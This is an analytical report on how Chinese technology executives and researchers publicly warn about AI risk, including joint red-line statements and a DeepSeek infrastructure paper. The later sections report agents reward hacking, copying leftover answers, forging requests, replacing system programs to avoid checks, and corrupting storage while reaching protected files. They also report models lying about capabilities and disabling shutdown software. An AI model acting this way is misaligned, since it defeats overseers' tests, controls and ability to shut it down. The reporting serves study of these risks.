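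Later that month, Zhou responded to Elon Musk's forecasts about superintelligence. Musk had suggested that humans may be only a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Sun Liming, a professor, feared that people would raise a species more intelligent than themselves and gradually give up their leading place to it. 快科技's *周鸿祎谈马斯克最疯狂的预言* (2026) reports that Zhou strongly agreed with Sun's concerns but thought the central issue was who owns the best AI, because ordinary people would get none of the new wealth if a few technology giants monopolised it. That is a real problem, but even if ownership were widely shared, a more intelligent species could still displace people, as Sun feared.

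### Loss of control as a certainty

Zhou explained his current view most fully in the October 2026 interview with 钛媒体, in which he called loss of control "certain" and unavoidable. He argued that agents can now act on factories and cities through the software connections that run them, and that AI can find security flaws faster and more cheaply than people can. He added that developers can give agents the experience of human hackers, and that while a perfect human hacker is rare, anyone with an agent 80% as good can make a thousand copies that never sleep. Recursive self-improvement, he said, might let AI change faster than humans can understand or control, though nobody has a mature method for it yet. He compared this to viruses, which people cannot wipe out because they keep evolving.

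Zhou also gave three reasons why an AI this powerful might misbehave. Criminals may misuse it and random errors may lead it astray, but he worried most about how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when it succeeds at a task. Zhou argued that this leaves every current model with a tendency to reach its goal by any means, and that when the goal is strong enough, the moral training added afterwards stops working. He compared this to respectable people looting a supermarket a week after the water and power fail. Even a harmless task may take an agent ten steps, and one of them may conflict with human interests.

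Zhou cited examples from his own company, 360. In internal tests, an agent that found the answers stored in another folder would copy them. When the company tried OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on its internal network, agents probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases. Zhou considers keeping OpenClaw inside a company more dangerous than a computer virus, because antivirus software can kill a virus. He also suggested that a country might ask an AI to solve global warming, and the AI might conclude that humanity was one of the variables.

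Zhou's examples show that agents will probably disobey sometimes, not that loss of control is certain. An agent that cheats in a test has not escaped control, since the testers can switch it off. He recognised the difference himself, saying that loss of control was certain but the amount of harm was not, since a pet mouse that gets loose is a nuisance and a pet tiger is a danger. He did not think today's systems would cause the severe outcomes, but thought that many of the current stories could come true in two or three years, the same period he had named in February 2023.

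Zhou proposes using AI agents to monitor a company's other agents, stop them when necessary and shut down their sandboxes, because human defenders are too slow. But if reward training makes every model pursue its goal by any means, that should include the monitoring agents. A monitoring agent with a narrow task and few permissions would be less dangerous than the agent it watches, though somebody would still have to check it.

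Zhou did not ask anyone to slow down. He said American companies were pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes, partly for publicity, and that companies were now embarrassed to claim AGI without a story about their model running out of control. He suspected the American companies of wanting regulation that would shut out competitors, just as nuclear powers promote non-proliferation, and tougher sanctions to slow Chinese open-source AI.

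This resembles the reaction of China's foreign ministry and state media to Amodei's proposal a few weeks earlier. But Zhou disagreed with those in China who call AI safety an American trap, a second "Star Wars" programme meant to distract the country. He found their view reasonable but one-sided, and insisted that loss of control "is not a lie", even if the Americans had embellished it. An executive who was only repeating the official line would not have needed to add this. Zhou still disagreed carefully, naming no official and putting his suspicion of American motives first.

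### What 360 had to gain

Zhou's company needed new business when the chatbot boom began. It expected a net loss of 2.5 billion yuan (about $362 million) for 2022, on revenue that had probably fallen 13% to 9.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global. On 30 March 2023, the day Zhou replied to the pause letter, its shares hit the 10% daily limit before closing up 2.4%. They had more than doubled since 7 February. Yicai Global links the day's rise to his prototype chatbot, which still gave many wrong answers. The shares rose 5.49% on the day Smart Brain launched in June.

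Investors were responding to news of AI products on these days, and there is no evidence that a warning ever moved the price. If Zhou wanted to lift 360's shares in 2023, a new chatbot was a more reliable way to do it than a prediction of disaster. Supporting a pause in AI development a day after showing off a prototype would also have been awkward, even though the pause would not have affected a model so far behind GPT-4.

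Warnings are more useful for selling security products. In June 2026 Zhou launched Tulongfeng, which searches software for flaws, and Yitianzhen, which responds to attacks automatically. In Caijing's *周鸿祎:AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which is marked as possible company publicity, he called Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, a "nuclear weapon" of the internet. He said that China must have its own Mythos and that Tulongfeng was already as capable. As in February 2023, he presented an American system as a danger and a Chinese equivalent as the answer. This time he also made a defensive argument, that China should find and repair its own flaws before an attacker does.

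360's count of flaws found by Tulongfeng grew quickly. Caijing gives 3,432 in June, of which regulators had confirmed 105. A month later, 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026) gives more than 6,000, with nearly 200 confirmed, and by October 钛媒体 was reporting more than 10,000. In both June and July, regulators had confirmed only about 3% of the total. Some of the other flaws may have been awaiting review, but the totals are the company's own claims.

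新浪网's article is close to an advertisement. It begins with Zhou's warning about the OpenAI accident, says that only companies with experience in both AI and security can manage the problem, and then presents 360 as one of them. It ends with Zhou urging the industry to adopt mature security products because little time remains.

### Salesman or believer

Zhou can be seen mainly as a salesman because his remedies match his company's products. He recommended small filtering models in 2023 while 360 was building them, and a national security model in 2025 after 360 had released one. In 2026 he recommended security agents and automated defence, which 360 also sells. His business gives him a reason to describe AI as dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not so dangerous that customers should stop using it.

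But some of what he said is hard to explain as salesmanship. The cage advice would have delayed sales of large models, including his own. In 2026 he predicted that large-model companies would "mercilessly" wipe out traditional security firms, according to 钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026). That is an uncomfortable prediction for the founder of an antivirus company, although it also encourages customers to buy the newer, AI-based products. And in October he said that American companies were exaggerating the danger, whereas someone who only wanted to frighten customers would have repeated those companies' stories without qualification.

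His basic policy also stayed the same from 2023 to 2026: China should develop AI quickly and add protection along the way. In October 2026 he was still advising companies to start with tools for individual employees and not to rush to connect agents to core systems. This was the cage idea again, though he now thought companies could move on to larger workflows after three to six months. His explanation of the danger changed from consciousness to goals, and he went from calling worry premature to saying that time was short. Those changes followed his product line, but also the spread of agents and an actual escape.

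It seems more likely that Zhou believes in developing AI first and securing it along the way, and that he also sells the security. Someone with that belief might well start a security company, and running one for twenty years would strengthen it. His commercial interest probably affects which remedies he proposes more than it affects his opinion that AI is dangerous. Only a demand that cost 360 money, such as a call to delay the sale of agents until outsiders had tested them, would clearly separate his belief from his commercial interest. His 2024 proposal for security evaluations came closest, but evaluations would also have created work for companies like his.

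Neither motive has given him a reason to ask for a slowdown, so his long record of tolerated warnings doesn't show what would happen to an executive who did. The authorities may well also allow him more alarming talk than the head of an ordinary AI company, because 360 does security work for them. He told 钛媒体 that over the years 360 had caught about 60 hacker groups with foreign military backing on the country's behalf.

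## Executives and former executives who signed joint warnings

Zhou never asked for a slowdown, but several people from Chinese technology companies have signed texts that would restrict AI development far more than anything he proposed. The most active is Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. He signed as a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he founded the Institute for AI Industry Research after leaving Baidu.

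### Zhang Yaqin's own warnings

In 2023 Zhang Yaqin compared AI to nuclear technology. He said that if humankind had a choice, it might be best not to discover dangerous materials such as uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote the remark in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* without saying where he made it. They were looking for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common his view was in China.

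The remark went further than anything he later signed, because it implied that people might be better off without the technology. But he also conceded that they no longer have that choice, and he described a danger without asking anyone to stop.

The comparison is imperfect. Governments can track uranium because it is a physical material and enriching it takes large plants, whereas anyone with a model's files can copy them. The nearest equivalents to enrichment plants are the large data centres where companies train models.

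In a 2024 article on his institute's website at Tsinghua University, Zhang Yaqin listed three dangers. Realistic fakes of politicians could distort elections. As AI moved into machines, living bodies, finance and the military, a model that ran out of control or fell into the wrong hands could do far more damage. Large models might also pose existential risks comparable to those of nuclear weapons and pandemics. He thought it was wrong to finish the technology first and leave the government to regulate it later, when it might be too late. He wrote the article in Chinese, so he used his strongest language with Chinese readers as well as foreigners.

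His essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"), dated 6 June 2024, makes five proposals. He wanted a grading system for models, with limits on where the most advanced ones could be used. Every robot would have a legal owner, either a person or a company, who would be responsible for it. Companies, state foundations and research institutes would put at least 10% of their investment in large models into research on AI risk. He also wanted red lines that no AI system may cross, and more coordination between countries.

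All five proposals are safeguards. He expected AGI to take 15 to 20 years and thought the industry around large models would be 100 times as big as the industry of the personal-computer era. He was therefore proposing rules for a boom he welcomed. His institute also does research on AI risk and governance, and might have received some of the 10%.

### What the joint statements demand

Zhang Yaqin had already signed stronger demands as part of a group. In October 2023 he helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at Ditchley Park near Oxford, with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The signers saw a serious risk that future AI systems would escape human control altogether, and believed AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. The full text is in the Center for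 Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

The signers wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would check the most advanced models. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their models would not cross these lines. The signers also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

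The Oxford text leaves the red lines undefined. Five months later, at the second dialogue in Beijing, the signers of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
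- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The Beijing signers repeated the request for a third of research budgets and put the burden of proof on developers, but left out the explicit demand for immediate shutdown. They added that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met global standards. This proposal was potentially more sensitive in China than talk of extinction, because outsiders would be judging Chinese law.

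The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, focused more on institutions. The signers asked for international agreements on responding to AI emergencies and for research into how to check developers' safety claims. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for some of that research through global funds, Fortune (2024) reported.

Nearly all of this is a request for safeguards. Immediate shutdown would apply only to a system that had crossed a red line, while other development continued. The red line on self-improvement comes closest to a call to stop, since it would prohibit one way of building AI unless people approved each step and took part in it.

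The spending demand would also slow companies down. Suppose a developer with a fixed research budget spends nothing on safety. If it moved a third of that budget to safety, a year's work on new abilities would take about eighteen months. With the 10% that Zhang Yaqin proposed in his essay, it would take a little over thirteen. The real delay would be shorter, because developers already do some safety research and part of it improves their products.

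Zhang Yaqin signed the one-third demand in both Oxford and Beijing, but asked for 10% when he wrote alone in Chinese. This demand would cost companies the most money, and he may have thought they were more likely to accept the lower figure. He was probably not avoiding a sensitive subject, because his Tsinghua article repeats the alarming Oxford demands for registration and immediate shutdown almost word for word.

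### Who signed while working for a company

Zhang Hongjiang also signed the joint warnings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. He had been chief executive of Kingsoft, a Chinese software company, but signed in Oxford as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research laboratory. Like Zhang Yaqin, he no longer had a company to protect, but the signatory lists of the dialogues and of two shorter public statements include people who did.

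| Text | Strongest demand | Kind of statement | Known signers from Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Mostly describes a danger | Research staff at SenseTime and ByteDance |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Shut down systems that cross red lines | Safeguards | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Prevent the development of systems that breach five red lines | Safeguards, plus a stop to some development | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (AsiaInfo), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
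| Venice, September 2024 | Agree on emergency plans and safety assurance | Safeguards | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it meets two conditions | Calls for a stop | Zhang Peng (Zhipu) |

Of the four signers in Beijing, Zhang Peng had the most to lose, because Zhipu's main business is building the kind of model that the red lines would restrict. Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, had the same commercial reason as Zhou to encourage safeguards, because RealAI specialises in AI security. Tian Suning chairs AsiaInfo, a software group, and runs an investment firm. Li Hang was ByteDance's head of research, and his signature did not commit the company.

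IDAIS lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among those who signed in Beijing. Chinese executives could attend a meeting there more easily, but those who signed evidently did not think it too dangerous to put their names to a text about "catastrophic or even existential risks".

They also had good reason to think that officials approved. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that on the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but enthusiasm at a private meeting does not commit a government to anything.

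Signing did not commit companies to much either. Zhipu's Zhang Peng agreed to a red line that no AI should improve itself without human approval and assistance, but by 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The two aims are hard to reconcile, though Zhipu could keep to the red line if people stayed closely involved.

### Extinction and superintelligence

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode named three Chinese academics as signers, including Zhang Yaqin. The longer list of signers also includes Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, and Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance. The list does not give the country where either of them works. HTC's president for China also signed, though HTC is a Taiwanese company.

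No head of a mainland Chinese AI company is known to have signed, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did. The Chinese executives may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never received the request. An American non-profit collected the signatures, and it may not have approached many people in Chinese companies. Most of those companies had also only recently begun to release chatbots.

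The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a stronger test of the limits on such speech, because it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, names Zhang Peng as a signer in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and in its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The indicator lists no signers at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but it also lists none at Elon Musk's xAI.

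So a serving Chinese chief executive endorsed a halt to one kind of AI. This is the strongest evidence so far that such a demand was not forbidden, but there are several reasons for caution.

Zhang Peng may have thought he could support a ban on superintelligence without changing Zhipu's plans for the next year. He considered full superintelligence unlikely by 2030, and Zhipu's stated aim is AGI, which the statement does not mention.

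The statement also allows a mild interpretation. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that it isn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The organisers presented it as an alternative to slowing AI development in general. Zhang Peng could likewise have defended his signature as support for the official position that AI must stay under human control. But the text does say "prohibition", and the prohibition would eventually bind Zhipu if its research succeeded.

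It is also unclear how many people in China noticed. Both confirmations come from the organiser, and no explanation from Zhang Peng or Zhipu is known. Foreign coverage tended to feature better-known names. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, gave Yao and Zhang Yaqin as its examples of Chinese signers.

Chinese state media were willing to discuss the demand itself. In February 2026 a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed the scientist Zeng Yi about superintelligence and the letter. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The choice of a scientist to make the case was typical, but editors would hardly have published that headline if the authorities had objected to the letter. Seven months later the foreign ministry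 was much harsher about Amodei's proposed slowdown. However, he runs an American competitor and wanted to slow the systems that companies are building now, so the two reactions do not clearly show a change in official attitudes over time.

### Commitments by companies

Companies have also made promises in their own names. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese model developers, joined later. Signers promised to set thresholds for severe risks from their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

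As written, this is a conditional promise to stop, and it covers the systems companies are actually building. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise it for setting them high or ignoring them. Signing took some staff time and exposed Zhipu to embarrassment if it broke its word. It also let Zhipu appear alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which was useful for a young company seeking customers abroad.

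Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic version on 24 December 2024. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counts 17, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to maintain safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight, and research the safety of the most advanced AI, especially agents and robots. These commitments are all safeguards, and they put less emphasis than the Seoul ones on deciding which risks would be unacceptable.

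The organiser was an industry alliance that works closely with a think tank under China's industry ministry. The think tank asked signers to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used in testing. The commitments were voluntary, with no binding enforcement, so signing again mainly took staff time. Refusing may well have been riskier than signing, since the request came from a body so close to a ministry.

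These signatures are therefore weak evidence of what company leaders believe. DeepSeek signed, but its leaders do not discuss extreme risks in public. The commitments do show that a Chinese company can promise to study the dangers of advanced AI without appearing disloyal, at least when a semi-official body has written the promise.

### What happened to the signers

None of the executives or former executives is known to have suffered for signing. In 2024 Zhang Yaqin became a senior adviser to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the British government commissioned and Bengio led. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement of research priorities whose contributors gave their personal views, lists him on its steering committee.

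Tsinghua, a state university, publicises his activities. In April 2026 he signed another IDAIS declaration in London, and his institute posted the full text in both languages as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A second department then published *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua probably would not have publicised the declaration if it considered the dialogues an embarrassment.

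The London declaration is mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it mentions loss of control as a later danger. Governments already worry about such attackers, so the subject is easier to raise with officials. But one demand would affect Chinese companies directly. If a model's hacking abilities passed an agreed threshold, a legal agreement would require its developer to test it before release and possibly delay the release. The signers thought this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled afterward. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models.

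Zhang Hongjiang is now the Beijing Academy's founding chairman, and Huang Tiejun has succeeded him as chairman. The change was probably not a punishment, because Huang and the academy's director, Wang Zhongyuan, also signed the Beijing statement. In February 2025 the academy and Tsinghua helped found the China AI Safety & Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, includes Chinese participation in the extinction-risk statement in its history of the network. These scientists and research leaders seem to have gained influence at home while signing warnings.

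The warnings also reached official publications. According to Concordia AI, experts at the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory wrote a commentary in which they quoted from the Venice meeting and called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns". Their commentary appeared in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body.

Zhang Peng was still running Zhipu in mid-2026. The company had listed its shares in Hong Kong that January, and its chairman thanked the Hong Kong government for its support, according to Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. In July, *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), from the Beijing municipal government, praised the company's newest model. Chinese companies have to file with the mainland securities regulator before they list in Hong Kong, so officials who wanted to punish Zhipu for its chief executive's signature had an easy opportunity.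 Any private criticism would not appear in these public records.

### Leaving a company, or signing in a group

Zhang Yaqin has explained his fears at length in Chinese, while the serving executives mostly just signed the warnings. He may feel freer to speak because he no longer has products that a regulator could delay. His nationality may also help. Tsinghua calls him a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for scholars who are not Chinese citizens. But no warnings from his years at Baidu are available for comparison, and large language models barely existed then, so his views on AI may have changed since he left.

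Professors also have a different role in Chinese policy debates. Sheehan observes that executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, while in China academics sit on the advisory bodies and business leaders are neither eager nor able to shape the discussion. An executive who becomes a professor gains an audience that expects advice on risk. This could explain much of the difference even if nobody had threatened him while he was in business.

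Signing in a group probably makes a warning safer. No single signer is responsible for the wording, and officials can't easily punish one without explaining why they spared the others. The signers in Beijing and Venice included Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. An executive could reasonably assume that a text Fu had signed was acceptable.

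The foreign signers are a less clear advantage. They make a warning part of international scientific cooperation, which the government encourages, partly because it fears exclusion from global rule-making. But they also make it easier to dismiss AI safety as an American trap. The superintelligence statement was riskier because it came from an American campaign and its signers included Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even then, Zhang Peng signed alongside Yao and Zhang Yaqin. He is not known to have defended the proposed ban in his own speeches or articles.

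## DeepSeek's public warnings, 2025 and 2026

On 7 November 2025, a few weeks after Zhang Peng signed the superintelligence statement, DeepSeek senior researcher Chen Deli gave a warning in his own words at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, did not attend. Some foreign coverage blurred the difference between a senior researcher and the head of the company, and Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* presented Chen's remarks as a worry of DeepSeek's "leadership".

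### Chen's timetable

Chen was answering a question about DeepSeek's success and its open-source approach, so he seems to have brought up the risks himself. According to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025), he was "extremely positive about the technology" but added, "I view the impact it could have on society negatively." He thought AI would be a great help in the short term but could threaten jobs in five to ten years and take over the rest of the work people do in ten to twenty. Then "society could face a massive challenge", and technology companies would have to "take the role of 'defender'".

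The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) has a fuller English version, in which Chen gives companies a different role in each period.

| Period | What Chen expected | What technology companies should be |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon period" in which people solve harder problems with AI's help | "Evangelists" who make AI widely available |
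| 5 to 10 years | AI replaces some jobs, and the risk of unemployment rises | "Whistle-blowers" who warn which jobs and skills are losing value |
| 10 to 20 years | AI may replace human labour widely and destabilise the social order | "Guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild society |

"Guardian" and "defender" are probably translations of the same Chinese word, but no transcript of the original has been found. Neither version mentions extinction or an AI that people cannot stop. Geopolitechs does report that Chen said guardians must ensure "human safety", so he may have been thinking of more than jobs.

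Chen argued that earlier inventions were tools of human intelligence, whereas AI could become an independent intelligence and perhaps surpass people. It might therefore destroy jobs without creating enough new ones. When machines took over weaving, people moved to work that machines couldn't do, but that wouldn't help if AI could do the new jobs too. Economists often reply that people would still have work as long as computing power was scarce, because its owners would use it where it earned most. But the remaining work might not pay a living wage. Chen's concern is reasonable, although neither Reuters nor Geopolitechs reports any basis for his dates.

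Chen's proposed solution is weaker than his warning. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reports that he wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear. A company that sells automation has a commercial reason not to publish such a list. DeepSeek would also struggle to act as a guardian, because anyone can download its models and use them to replace staff. On Chen's timetable, companies would not have to start warning the public until about 2030.

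### Whether job losses count

Chen's forecast for the next five to ten years describes a severe but ordinary economic problem, so this report does not count it as a warning of catastrophe. His forecast for ten to twenty years narrowly counts, because he describes a shock to the whole social order. He also spoke for a company, in place of its founder.

Unless at least one of these forecasts counts as a warning, nobody speaking for DeepSeek has publicly warned of catastrophe. If the later one counts, then China's best-known AI start-up sent Chen to a government event and he predicted upheaval across society. His remarks don't show that he fears loss of control, and they are little evidence of whether DeepSeek's leaders do.

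Warnings about unemployment may test the limits on speech more than warnings about extinction. Unemployment is already a political problem in China, where the statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023 after it reached a record. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought Chen had come close to "a topic Beijing has spent years trying to bury".

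Gizmodo disagreed, writing that Chen sounded like "the literal party line". Its main evidence was that Xi Jinping had called, about a week earlier, for a global body to govern AI. This is weak evidence, because a person can support a global regulator without expecting most paid work to disappear. But Chen did present job losses as a matter of corporate responsibility, and Yaqiu Wang found that worries about AI and jobs circulate more easily when framed that way. He also asked nothing of the government and did not suggest slowing down.

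### A national success on a government stage

The Chinese government organises the Wuzhen conference. The moderator was Wang Jian, who heads the AI committee on which Zhou Hongyi serves. DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou companies, which the Chinese press calls the city's "six little dragons", appeared together. The other five sent their founders.

AI Proem's *China's AI 'Six Dragons' Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen* suggests that local officials may have encouraged the companies to appear and that speculation about stock market listings may have added pressure. Without such pressure, DeepSeek would have been an unlikely guest. Reuters reports that the company's only public appearance since its breakthrough in January had been in February, when Liang met Xi at a televised gathering of entrepreneurs. Neither Liang nor the company had commented publicly on their success, and they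 had skipped the major Chinese technology conferences. Liang is not known to have said anything about AI risk in those months.

By then the government was presenting DeepSeek as a symbol of China's technological strength and its resilience to American sanctions. This probably gave Chen some protection. Punishing him would have embarrassed the organisers who had put him on the main stage, and foreign reporters would have noticed. But the same attention made a mistake more damaging. Reuters is unlikely to have reported a pessimistic remark by an employee of a little-known company. Officials had also already told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval.

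Sending Chen, a researcher, instead of Liang reduced that risk. If the remarks had caused trouble, DeepSeek could have called them Chen's personal opinion, which would have been much harder if Liang had made them. Liang may have been absent simply because he was avoiding conferences anyway. Still, DeepSeek's standing seems to have protected Chen that day and given the company good reason not to give such speeches often.

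Public warnings have probably become riskier for DeepSeek since then. 刘 (2026) reports for Yicai, in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, that DeepSeek completed its first round of outside funding in June 2026 and was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. A second round reportedly valued it at about 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek now has investors who could lose money over a careless remark, and it needs regulators to approve the listing.

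### How the Chinese media handled Chen

One state outlet left the warning out. Guangming Net's *硬核又温暖,杭州“六小龙”乌镇首次同台对话* (2025), an article from the website of a Party-run newspaper, says of Chen's team only that it was aiming for AGI, working on difficult technology and thinking long term. The article includes setbacks that the companies had overcome, such as a robot dog's rubber feet wearing out within hours, but not the problem that Chen expected to get worse.

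This was not a general ban, since DIGITIMES drew partly on a report in STAR Market Daily, a mainland financial publication. RTHK, Hong Kong's government-run broadcaster, put the warning in a headline, *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Guangming Net's editors probably wanted a cheerful article, as China Daily's may have when they left out Zhou's forecast of conscious AI.

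### "Agent execution is untrustworthy"

The warning that commentators attribute to Liang himself comes from a technical paper DeepSeek released in September 2026. Thorbecke's column the following month describes the paper as a blunt warning about how AI agents behave. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) calls it Liang's paper.

Both descriptions make the paper sound more personal than it is. It has more than 130 authors, with Liang's name last, according to 范's article for The Paper, *DeepSeek最新智能体论文* (2026). *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is about computing infrastructure, and describes how DeepSeek runs the sandboxes in which it trains and tests agents. One unit of the system, with about 160 machines, runs some three million sandboxes a day.

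"Agent execution is untrustworthy" is the sixth of seven facts about agents that engineers must allow for, listed between the variety of software that agents need and the frequent interruptions to their work. Huang and colleagues explain that agents may damage files, use up resources or interfere with other parts of the system. This is the kind of assumption security engineers routinely make about code they haven't checked, not a prediction about society.

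The agents' behavior is more worrying than that sentence. If an agent passes a test by finding a leftover copy of the answer, reinforcement learning rewards it as if it had solved the problem, which makes it more likely to look for leftover answers next time. Researchers call this reward hacking.

DeepSeek's agents searched system files and logs for answers. They also tried to forge user requests and replace a basic system program to avoid checks. When engineers restricted access to files, one agent tried to reach a protected file by swapping its contents with another file's, which corrupted the storage system and forced it to shut down. Other agents looked for servers they could reach, or downloaded newer versions of a program that already contained the feature they were supposed to write.

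Agents also caused damage by accident. One crashed a machine's operating system with a careless file search. Another was supposed to attack a separate target as a security exercise, but ran the attack inside its own container and crashed that instead.

Huang and colleagues propose closer monitoring to spot new problems, and two kinds of access control. One limits which files and internal channels an agent can use, even if it has administrator rights inside its sandbox. The other gives each task a list of permitted network destinations, which can change as the task moves between stages. An agent could then download a software package it needs but could not look elsewhere for the answer.

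The paper acknowledges that these controls "address only part of the problem" and do not provide a general defence against destructive behaviour. It gives no figures for how often agents misbehaved or how much the controls helped, because the experiments measured only the platform's performance. Its conclusion does not mention misbehaviour.

DeepSeek also gives agents a good deal of responsibility. Agents build many of the environments used to train other agents, and researchers check the results on an internal platform. With permission, agents can also set up projects and pass on part of their computing allowance. 范 describes a cycle in which agents build training environments, new agents train in them, and stronger agents build more. This is a step towards recursive self-improvement, although people still design and oversee the process.

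### A forecast and a fault report

In the DeepSeek paper, Huang and colleagues describe damage to their own computers and forecast nothing worse, so it does not count as a warning of catastrophe. It is still better evidence of danger than Chen's speech, because it reports things that agents had already done, in enough detail for other engineers to look for the same problems. Nobody can yet check Chen's large claim about the next two decades.

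Zhou reported similar cheating at 360 a few weeks later and concluded that loss of control was certain, while DeepSeek's engineers concluded that they needed better access controls. Genre probably explains part of this difference, because the purpose of a systems paper is to solve a problem, not to discuss where it might lead.

A technical paper is also politically safer because most of its readers are specialists, and the alarming part appears deep in the text, immediately followed by a remedy. The commercial risk may be greater, because DeepSeek was admitting that its own agents cheat, but customers already knew of similar behaviour in American models.

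Although Liang's name is on the paper, he may not have written the sentence about trust or share the fears that others read into it. He presumably did not object to publishing the examples, which is some evidence of openness about faults but very little evidence of his view of catastrophe.

### What DeepSeek did afterwards

The Chinese press reported the agents' misbehaviour openly. Liu called the section describing it one of the more interesting parts of the paper, and Fan wrote that agents were actively looking for loopholes and cheating. Both wrote for state-owned media groups in the month that an official framework warned that AI might exceed human control.

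Outsiders soon found related problems. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reported a case in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities. In October a Chinese AI safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Access controls like those DeepSeek uses in training would not protect a customer who runs the model without them.

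DeepSeek is not known to have corrected, withdrawn or repeated Chen's warning, or to have punished him for it, though a private reprimand would leave no public trace. According to 字母榜's *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* (2026), DeepSeek set out in June 2026 to at least double the size of every department, and its recruitment notice said that humanity was on the eve of AGI and invited applicants to witness a new era. A company is unlikely to predict the end of jobs while recruiting, so the notice's cheerful tone is weak evidence of what DeepSeek thinks about that risk.

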